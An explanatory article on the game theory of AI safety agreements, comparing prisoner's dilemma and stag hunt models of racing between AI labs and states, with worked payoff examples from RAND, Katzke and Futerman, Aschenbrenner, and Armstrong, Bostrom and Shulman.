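# When rivals will keep to mutual AI safety restrictions: the game theory

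## What does it mean for an AI safety agreement to be stable?

An AI safety agreement is an arrangement in which rival developers, or rival governments, each accept a limit on how they build or use artificial intelligence (AI). In the smallest case, two companies, A and B, are both training the most capable models they can, and each agrees to spend 60 days testing every new model before using it to help build the next one. Both have reasons to keep the agreement, because the tests may catch a dangerous fault and because if A stops waiting, B will probably stop too. But a company that skips the wait while its rival doesn't gains two months with every model, which gives each a reason to break it. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the agreement is stable if neither company would do better by breaking it while the other keeps it.

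### What the parties give up

A restriction is any limit on developing or using AI that a party accepts for the sake of safety. Restrictions range from light to heavy, with testing and inspection near the light end. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Later that month, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

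Limits on capability go further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lab would cross each limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a lab could presumably stay within the limit and still make its models considerably more capable.

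A compute cap limits the computing power used to train a model, so a developer that respects one gives up larger training runs that its rivals can still carry out. A pause stops development beyond some point. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he wants progress to slow.

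All of these have drawbacks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a tax on capability, because checks and staged releases reduce the risk but also slow progress. Slowing down hurts a party most when its rival doesn't do the same. If A and B both wait 60 days, neither loses ground to the other, but if only A waits, it falls two months behind with each model. A party's safety handicap is the speed, capability or chance of winning that it gives up by keeping to the restriction while a rival races. Racing here means developing AI without the restriction, openly or in secret.

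People inside the industry describe their position in similar terms. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that labs could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but the plans industry leaders have proposed depend on rivals doing the same. Anthropic's choices show roughly how large the difference between acting alone and acting together can be. It adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a law that would cover everyone, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

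Still, 14 days is more than zero, and Parekh also reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei argues that recruits and sometimes customers prefer careful companies, which pushes competitors to copy their practices. If he is right, a company that holds back alone loses less than the length of the delay suggests. But the evidence is mostly his account of his own company, and he concedes that commercial pressure toward carelessness is "very real".

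### Players, payoffs and best replies

Game theorists describe a situation like this in terms of players, strategies and payoffs. The players are the parties that choose, here companies A and B. A strategy is an option a player can choose, here keeping to the restriction or racing. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. A company might care mainly about profit, and a government about survival, prosperity and standing among other states. Players choose based on the payoffs as they see them, so a developer that thinks its technology is harmless will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

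Two players with two strategies each can produce four outcomes, and if the players are alike, four payoffs are enough to describe the game. Each side gets R if both keep to the restriction and P if both race. If only one side races, it gets T and the other gets S. The letters stand for "reward", "punishment", "temptation" and "sucker's payoff". The numbers in the table are made up, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

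| | B keeps to the restriction | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the restriction** | R, R (4, 4) | S, T (0, 6) |
| **A races** | T, S (6, 0) | P, P (2, 2) |

A player's best reply is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B keeps to the restriction, A gets 4 by keeping to it too and 6 by racing, so A's best reply is to race. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 2 from racing, so racing is again its best reply. A dominant strategy is one that is the best reply to everything the other player might do. Racing is dominant for A in this table, and by symmetry for B.

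An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as no player having a profitable deviation, meaning a switch that raises its own payoff while the other player's choice stays fixed. For the two companies, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when R is at least as large as T, and mutual racing is an equilibrium when P is at least as large as S. In the table, T (6) is larger than R (4) and P (2) is larger than S (0), so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and each company gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get from mutual restraint.

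### How the order of the numbers changes the game

Nothing forces the payoffs into that order. Changing one or two of the numbers changes what a self-interested company should do.

| Game | R | T | P | S | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Restrain | Race |
| Deadlock | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
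| Restraint dominant | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Restrain | Restrain |
| Chicken | 4 | 6 | −1 | 0 | Race | Restrain |

The prisoner's dilemma has T above R above P above S. Cobben and colleagues give the example of a defense minister negotiating with a rival state over autonomous weapons. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival honors the limits, and the worst is to honor them while the rival accelerates. Whatever the other does, each state does better by accelerating, but both end up worse off if they both accelerate than if they both hold back. Journalists usually have this game in mind when they write about AI labs, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), though researchers dispute whether it fits.

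Now suppose T, the payoff for racing alone, drops from 6 to 3, perhaps because an untested model could ruin the company that built it. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each company now does best to hold back if the other does, but still does best to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both companies prefer mutual restraint.

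In a deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. A burdensome restriction that prevents little harm could create a deadlock by lowering R below P. Neither side would then want a voluntary agreement, however well they could monitor it. At the other extreme, racing may be so dangerous that a company does best to hold back even if its rival races. Such a company needs no agreement to restrain it. In Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other, each company would like to be the only one racing but would rather hold back than have both race. Its pure-strategy equilibria (those without randomizing) have one side racing and the other holding back.

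These examples give both companies the same payoffs, which real rivals seldom have. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leading state prefers to pause and the trailing state prefers to race. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if neither side's T exceeds its R, so when payoffs differ, T and R have to be compared separately for each side.

A description of two rivals and a dangerous technology does not determine their payoffs, so it can be hard to tell which game they are playing. When Cobben and colleagues had an AI model match 604 risks from a public catalogue to six standard games, the model found about three plausible games per risk. They had told the model to be generous, so this figure probably overstates the ambiguity.

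### Desirable, stable and selected

People arguing about AI agreements often treat three questions as one: whether mutual restraint is better for all parties, whether it is an equilibrium, and whether the parties will reach that equilibrium.

Mutual restraint is desirable for the parties when R is above P. Most people who call for a slowdown are defending this claim, but it doesn't show that an agreement would hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, R is above P and the agreement still collapses unless something outside the game changes the payoffs. The claim also covers only the players, so two companies might both profit from slowing down while their customers lose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note critics' related worry that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

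Stability depends on R and T, so an outcome can become desirable without becoming stable. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is an example. In a single round, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. This is a deadlock, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones if nothing goes wrong. But unsafe play also builds up a private risk of disaster. Over a whole race, before subtracting that risk, the ratio of two unsafe players' payoffs to two safe players' payoffs is 68 to 59. A 9 in 68 chance of losing everything, about 13%, therefore cancels the advantage, and above that level mutual safety is better for both. Unsafe play is still the tempting choice in every round.

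Selection is the question of which equilibrium the players reach when there is more than one. In the stag hunt above, suppose A thinks B will keep to the restriction with probability q. Restraint then earns A an average of 4q, and racing earns 3q + 2(1 − q). Restraint is better only if q is above two-thirds. In general the required confidence is

q > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

So even a company that prefers mutual restraint should race if it thinks its rival is only 60% likely to comply. Game theorists call mutual restraint the payoff-dominant equilibrium here, because it gives both players their highest payoff. Mutual racing is the risk-dominant equilibrium, because racing has the higher expected payoff against a rival who is equally likely to race or hold back. The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If T fell to 1, the required confidence would drop from 67% to 40%,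 and mutual restraint would be risk-dominant too.

Equilibria of both kinds also coexist in more detailed models. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, while the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as AI capability gets further ahead of safety work. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from an equal start is not. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing (holding capability close to what safety work can support) is. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the firms will play. In the simulated stag hunts in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings of players settled on the better equilibrium, but two AI agents facing each other settled on the worse one at every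 setting tried.

These distinctions affect what a signed agreement can do. In a stag hunt, a public promise may be enough if it makes each side confident that the other will comply, and evidence of compliance helps for the same reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence does not remove the temptation to defect, so the agreement must change what a defector (a party that races while the others keep to the restriction) can expect to gain. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic floated a coordinated pause, it said the leading labs would have to take part and there would have to be a credible way to show they had slowed. Meeting those conditions would solve the assurance problem. Whether it would also deter cheating depends on what the others would do after catching a cheater and whether they would still have time to do it.

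### Four quantities that move the payoffs

The size of the safety handicap has the most direct influence. A larger handicap raises T and lowers S, because the restrained party's lost ground becomes the racer's lead.

A longer detection lag, the time between the start of a defection and its discovery, raises T because the defector can race alone for longer. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, a company that races alone for a tenth of the contest gets 6 during that time and 2 for the rest, once its rival has also started racing. It averages 2.4, compared with the 4 it would have had from restraint. This averaging doesn't apply if the early lead decides the whole contest. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period, a longer period makes breaking away more attractive, since the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

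Punishment lowers T only to the extent that the defector expects the others to carry it out. A punishment is credible if the punisher would still want to carry it out after the defection. Future dealings between the same parties can provide a credible punishment, since each can threaten to withdraw its own restraint.

Danger to the defector lowers both T and P, because what a developer builds while racing may harm it. Whether S also falls depends on who else is harmed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the risk falls only on the unsafe player, so S doesn't change. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues, a disaster harms both sides. This lowers S too, because a rival's racing can harm a developer that held back.

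## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Nobody can observe R, T, P and S directly, so people who disagree about which game the AI race resembles are mostly guessing at what determines the payoffs, such as how much the winner gains and how dangerous it is to rush. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, builds those guesses into a model simple enough to solve by hand. The model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

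### A model that produces both games

Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, how to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each can show restraint by following a baseline program, or race by following an accelerated one that gives up some risk mitigation for speed.

The country that develops AGI first gets A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the second country can adopt what the first has built. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the country that holds back comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Whether one country races or both do, each country's payoff also falls by c, which represents the harm that rushed AGI might cause through misuse, loss of control or a war between great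 powers.

The payoffs follow from these assumptions:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

The payoffs are simpler to write if G stands for the value of a head start. A country that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so G = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The other payoffs are then T = R + G − c, P = R − c and S = R − c − G.

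If G is larger than c, racing alone beats mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, though Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game".

Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. Then G is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2.

| | R | T | P | S | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.8 | 7 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 5 | Race | Race |
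| c = 2 | 7 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.8 | Restrain | Race |

The prize and the handicap are the same in both rows, but the danger a country brings on itself by breaking an agreement differs. In the first row, that danger is 0.8, less than the 1.2 the country gains from its head start, so it comes out ahead. In the second row, the danger is 2, so the country loses by cheating.

Racing is the best reply to racing in both rows because P − S always equals G. Once a rival is racing, the danger already exists, so joining in adds none and wins back the lost ground. This depends on c being fixed, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model. If a second racer increased the danger, raising c from 2 to 3.5, P would fall to 3.5. Holding back against a racer would still earn 3.8, so restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

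Roussel and colleagues get that result, which they call Safe Harmony, when the cost of catastrophe is high enough. Their "Trust" world is the stag hunt. Their "Preemption" world covers every case in which mutual racing is the only equilibrium, which includes the prisoner's dilemma and other games.

The RAND model also assumes that the countries have the same payoffs and beliefs, and that each chooses only once. (A repeated version adds the returns that countries earn on the way to AGI.) Still, the model reduces the question of whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt to whether G or c is larger.

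### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against an AI treaty in *The free world must prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He thinks a lead of only months could be enough to gain that advantage if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

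Aschenbrenner argues that arms control would be extremely unstable under those conditions because "breakout" is too easy. A breakout is a defection that gains a decisive advantage before the others can respond. He compares the nuclear arms control of the 1980s with complete disarmament. Arms control left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a cheater who built more still couldn't expect to overpower the other side. If neither side had any warheads, a cheater who secretly built some could threaten everyone. He thinks an AI agreement would resemble disarmament, since a secret crash program could leave the complying side permanently behind.

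Aschenbrenner argues that fear of the technology can't be relied on to hold an agreement together, because governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand what they would lose by coming second. In RAND's terms, a government that learns that c is large also learns that A − B is large. This is probably his best argument, because it doesn't require anyone to be ignorant or reckless.

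He doesn't rule out agreements altogether. He wants the United States to build a lead of perhaps two years, spend part of it on safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that this plan would work. China would have to hold off from attacking while an attack could still prevent its defeat. The US government would also have to care about using its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

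Hunter Ash, a commentator who says he is about as far from an "AI safetyist" as possible, argues that nuclear deterrence is not a good model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve to retaliate. But if AGI is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it and "firing" it are the same act. A country that has kept to an agreement has nothing to retaliate with when it learns that its rival has finished building AGI. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of disaster is well above 50%.

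*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects other arguments from advocates of racing before disputing their conclusion. Aligned AGI (AGI that does what its designers intend) could cure diseases and speed up growth, so a delay would postpone these benefits even if both sides accepted it. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, in which case slowing down would improve safety less than it seems to. The first argument lowers R and the second shrinks c. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the advocates' position with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone, and say that only the order of the numbers matters.

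A country can also hold a rival back by damaging its program. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Destabilizing new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, so danger plays much the same role in his models as c does in RAND's.

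### The case for a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the advocates' premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. They grant that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then ask what would happen to a country that tried to win the race.

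The project's first problem would be the risk of war. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. The racing country would be safe from attack only if the rival didn't grasp what was at stake, couldn't see the project, or expected to win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman think that a rival unaware of the stakes would contradict the premises, and that a project of that size would be unlikely to stay hidden. If the rival expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Espionage wouldn't make the plan work either, because a rival that could steal the research would keep pace, and one that couldn't would have more reason to attack.

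If the country finished anyway, it would have to control what it had built. Its advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose too fast for others to catch up, and that speed would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the country kept control, the result could be ruinous for a democracy. A system that can defeat every foreign army can also overpower courts, legislatures and the domestic military, so nobody could check the few people in charge of it.

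Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments would rather hold back together than race alone. That puts T below R and makes the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs, in the order that fits their definition, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, offers a formula for how dangerous the technology has to be. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and its rival loses W. With probability p the builder loses control, and both sides suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. A side that builds alone can therefore expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is worse than mutual restraint if

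p > W / (W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's 50% is right only if D is no greater than W, which in this model means that disaster is no worse than losing to the rival. Extinction is presumably worse, so the post gives a good reason to reject his figure, though it can't establish the values of p and D.

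### What the two camps disagree about

Both sides of this dispute can accept that the stakes are enormous. Aschenbrenner worries about losing control of AI as well as about losing to China. He writes that a victory in a neck-and-neck race might be pyrrhic and that safety could require a six-month delay at a critical moment. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that AI would give a decisive military advantage.

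Enormous stakes also don't determine which game the race is. If A − B and c both grow tenfold, so does G, and the game stays the same. The stag hunt position requires c to grow faster than G. Katzke and Futerman give plausible reasons to expect that, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they show that the danger would be severe but not how it compares with the value of a head start.

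Part of the disagreement is about secrecy. The threat of war can deter a defector only if it expects the others to notice its project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman think huge data centers would reveal the project, while Aschenbrenner imagines a crash program that succeeds in secret. If he is right, the defector avoids war but still faces the other two dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe.

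Which game the countries are in also depends on how far a restrained country falls behind. In the running example with c = 2, reducing x from 0.3 to 0.1 raises G from 1.2 to 2.4 and turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Breakout has this effect because a restrained country that can't respond in time has little chance of coming first. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would enable complete domination. If a rival could catch up later, A − B would be smaller, and a modest c would be enough for a stag hunt.

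Restraint also means different things in these models. In RAND's model, restrained countries still develop AGI, and each has an even chance of coming second. Racing is tempting partly because it reduces that chance, so which game it is depends on how bad second place is. If second place meant domination by the rival, so that B fell from 4 to −1, G would rise to 2.2 and exceed a c of 2. (Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive.) In the LessWrong post, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody comes second under mutual restraint and the harm of losing doesn't affect the threshold for p. A testing requirement and a full pause could therefore be different games, even between the same two countries.

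The size of c probably varies with the restriction too. For a 60-day testing period on the next commercial model, the disaster that a lone cheater risks may be small compared with a two-month lead, so a prisoner's dilemma is plausible. The case for a stag hunt is much stronger for a ban on superintelligence. Most of the theoretical work that favors the stag hunt concerns superintelligence or AGI, and it comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Leonard Dung, for example, is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and the paper by Roussel and colleagues.

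Aschenbrenner says that breakout is tempting and that each side will fear that others will give in. The temptation makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear can lead to racing in a stag hunt too. So even if his critics are right that the game is a stag hunt, he could still be right that the agreement would fail.

### How much confidence restraint requires

In RAND's model, racing gains a country G whatever its rival does, but it adds to the danger only if the rival would have held back. Since P − S is G and R − T is c − G, the general formula for the confidence that restraint requires reduces to

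q ≥ G / c.

With G = 1.2 and c = 2, the required confidence is 0.6. A country that sees a 50% chance of its rival showing restraint expects 5.4 from restraint and 5.6 from racing, so it races, even though it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome. If its rival reasons the same way, both race and get 5 each, instead of the 7 each would get from mutual restraint.

A game that barely qualifies as a stag hunt is therefore of little use. If c is 1.25, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but each side must be 96% sure that the other will show restraint. If c is 6, 20% is enough. Katzke and Futerman likewise say that the critical probability falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, concludes from this that governments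 need only basic confidence in each other and can tolerate imperfect verification.

With the payoffs in the table from *The Manhattan Trap* (10, 2, 1 and 0), the required confidence is only 1/9, or about 11%. Another example in the paper implies a far stricter requirement. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would be equally bad for the United States whether or not China kept control. The United States builds, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The two examples are consistent, since the second leaves out the danger of war and domestic upheaval, but they show that whether "basic confidence" is enough depends heavily on the numbers.

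The fear of losing also raises the level of trust each side needs. In the LessWrong model, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance of happening, each side needs to be 44% sure that the other will cooperate before it does the same. If losing to the rival were three times as bad as winning is good, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the figure would rise to 62%. The post is right that the harm of losing doesn't turn its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but that harm can still cause a race because it makes misplaced trust more harmful.

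Mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the required confidence is at most one half, which here means that c is at least 2G, or 2.4 in the running example. If c is between 1.2 and 2.4, the game is a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is better for both countries but racing is the safer bet. The example's c of 2 is in that range.

### How private doubts turn into racing

So far we have assumed that each country knows what the other stands to gain and lose. In practice, Washington doesn't know how dangerous Beijing thinks superintelligence is, and it can't be sure what Beijing believes about Washington. In Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), two players decide whether to acquire new weapons, and neither knows how strongly the other is inclined to arm. Almost all types of player would prefer that neither side armed, but a small minority would arm whatever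 the other did. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium, in which both sides are certain to arm even if both would much rather that neither did.

The same thing can happen in RAND's model. Suppose G is still 1.2, but each government has its own private estimate of c, equally likely to be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.1. A government wants to race against a restrained rival only if its estimate is below 1.2, which has a 10% chance of happening. The other 90% of the time, it prefers mutual restraint.

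| Step | Most that a government can expect its rival to hold back | It races if its estimate of c is below | Chance that it races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.20 | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 3 | 77% | 1.57 | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 2.24 | 100% |

A government whose estimate is 1.3 would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. But it knows there is a 10% chance that the rival will race regardless, so it can be at most 90% confident. At 1.3 it needs to be 92% confident, so it races. A government whose estimate is 1.5 then has less reason to trust its rival, so it races as well, and so on, until the governments most afraid of the technology are racing too, even if no government is mistaken about anything.

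Racing can stop spreading early. If the estimates range from 1.1 to 4.1, about 3% of governments would race against a restrained rival, and racing spreads only until about 6% do. Most governments then see enough danger that a small doubt about the rival doesn't change their choice. Universal racing is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

The initial doubt can come from what governments say about each other. Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China. In their view, China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, but it may feel compelled to race if the American story of an AI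 race takes hold. They concede that their evidence concerns what China does in public. A worried government would point out that a secret program would look much the same from outside.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes a related objection to the word "race". Developers are plainly going fast, but that doesn't show that going fast is in even their selfish interest. If enough people on each side take the other's speed as proof that T exceeds R, they may race even though the game is a stag hunt.

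### Reassuring a rival

Each side could tell the other that it intends to hold back, but a country that plans to race would say the same thing. In the running example with c = 2, a racing country gets 6.2 if its rival holds back and 5 if it doesn't, so it benefits if a false promise persuades its rival to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström found, however, that if players who always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which talking beforehand brings the chance of an arms race close to zero.

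Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, studied a stronger kind of reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A country can prove its intentions with a costly signal, a concession that only a trustworthy country would be willing to make. His main historical case is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted large arms cuts and announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

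RAND's payoffs show how large such a concession has to be. Suppose the first country is known to put c at 2, and it thinks the second is equally likely to put c at 2 or at 0.8. A country that puts c at 0.8 would always race, so the first can be at most 50% confident that the second will hold back. It needs 60% confidence to hold back itself, so without further evidence both countries race. Now suppose the second country makes a concession before the game begins.

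- If it puts c at 2, being trusted moves it from mutual racing (5) to mutual restraint (7). It would pay up to 2 for that.
- If it puts c at 0.8, being trusted moves it from mutual racing (6.2) to racing alone (7.4). It would pay up to 1.2.

A concession that lowers a country's payoff by 1.5 therefore distinguishes a trustworthy country from a cheater, because only the trustworthy one makes it. The first country can then safely hold back. In general, the loss has to lie between G and the trustworthy country's c, and such a loss exists whenever that country is in a stag hunt. If the loss is smaller than G, the concession doesn't show that a country is trustworthy, because a cheater would make it too.

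AI developers may find it hard to make concessions of the right size. Obvious concessions, such as delaying a training run or opening a laboratory to inspectors, also give the rival an advantage. If the rival turns out to be untrustworthy, the country that made the concession will be further behind in the race. Small steps that each side can match before taking the next would limit this risk, but they are also the easiest to fake.

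Katzke and Futerman explain that verification gives each side evidence of what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. They doubt that any realistic public commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, so they put more weight on monitoring. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that shared fear of AGI will produce cooperation only if the two countries can check each other's compliance.

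Companies face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Anthropic gives something up by waiting 14 days, and rivals might reasonably take that as a sign of good faith. But the wait is evidence of good faith only if a company that planned to cheat would have been unwilling to wait two weeks to win its rivals' trust.

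## How large a safety handicap can mutual restraint survive?

RAND's model represents the safety handicap with x, the chance that a restrained country still comes first against a racing one. The table keeps the running example's prizes (10 for first, 4 for second) and varies only x, which changes G, the value of a head start.

| x | G | c needed for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium | c needed for it to be risk-dominant |
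|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

When x falls from 0.45 to 0.1, the danger c has to be eight times as large to deter cheating. If c is 2, mutual restraint survives until x drops to about 0.17, but if c is 0.8, it survives only until x drops to about 0.37.

But G cannot exceed 3, which is half the difference between the two prizes, even if a restrained country has no chance of coming first. A danger above 3 therefore deters cheating however large the handicap is.

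In RAND's model, x is given and each country can choose between only two programs. Real developers can cut corners to varying degrees, and how much they gain by doing so depends on the technology.

### How many corners competing teams cut

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses its own safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

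A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The remaining letter, µ, measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that bonus is small compared with the differences in skill. If µ is 0.5, even the least capable team can beat any fully cautious rival by dropping all its precautions.

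Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are in identical positions, so we can look for an equilibrium in which all choose the same safety level, z. Each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth ze more than losing to an equally careful rival, because the team gets z instead of z(1 − e). The gain is εze/µ.
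- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

z = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ/(en) is above 1.

With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5, but either could then gain by taking fewer precautions.

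Taking full precautions lowers a team's score by one point, which is 1/µ of the range between the weakest and strongest possible teams. According to the formula, full safety is an equilibrium if that fraction is at most 1/(en). The limit is half the range for two bitter rivals (e = 1) and a fifth of it for five.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's. At maximum enmity it loses nothing by trying, so the leader can stay ahead only if its own safety level is no higher than Δ. With lower enmity, that limit rises to Δ/e, up to 1. When µ is 1, two randomly chosen capabilities differ by one third on average, so at maximum enmity the winner's average safety is also one third, and the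 probability of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

When a team knows nothing about capabilities, many of its safety cuts are wasted because it would have won or lost anyway. If it can see a rival close behind, it knows that a small cut could decide the race. A leader that is far ahead has less reason to cut safety, but when capabilities are random, large leads are less common than small ones.

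The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, teams are safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. But teams that know their own strength may become more or less careful when they also learn their rivals'.

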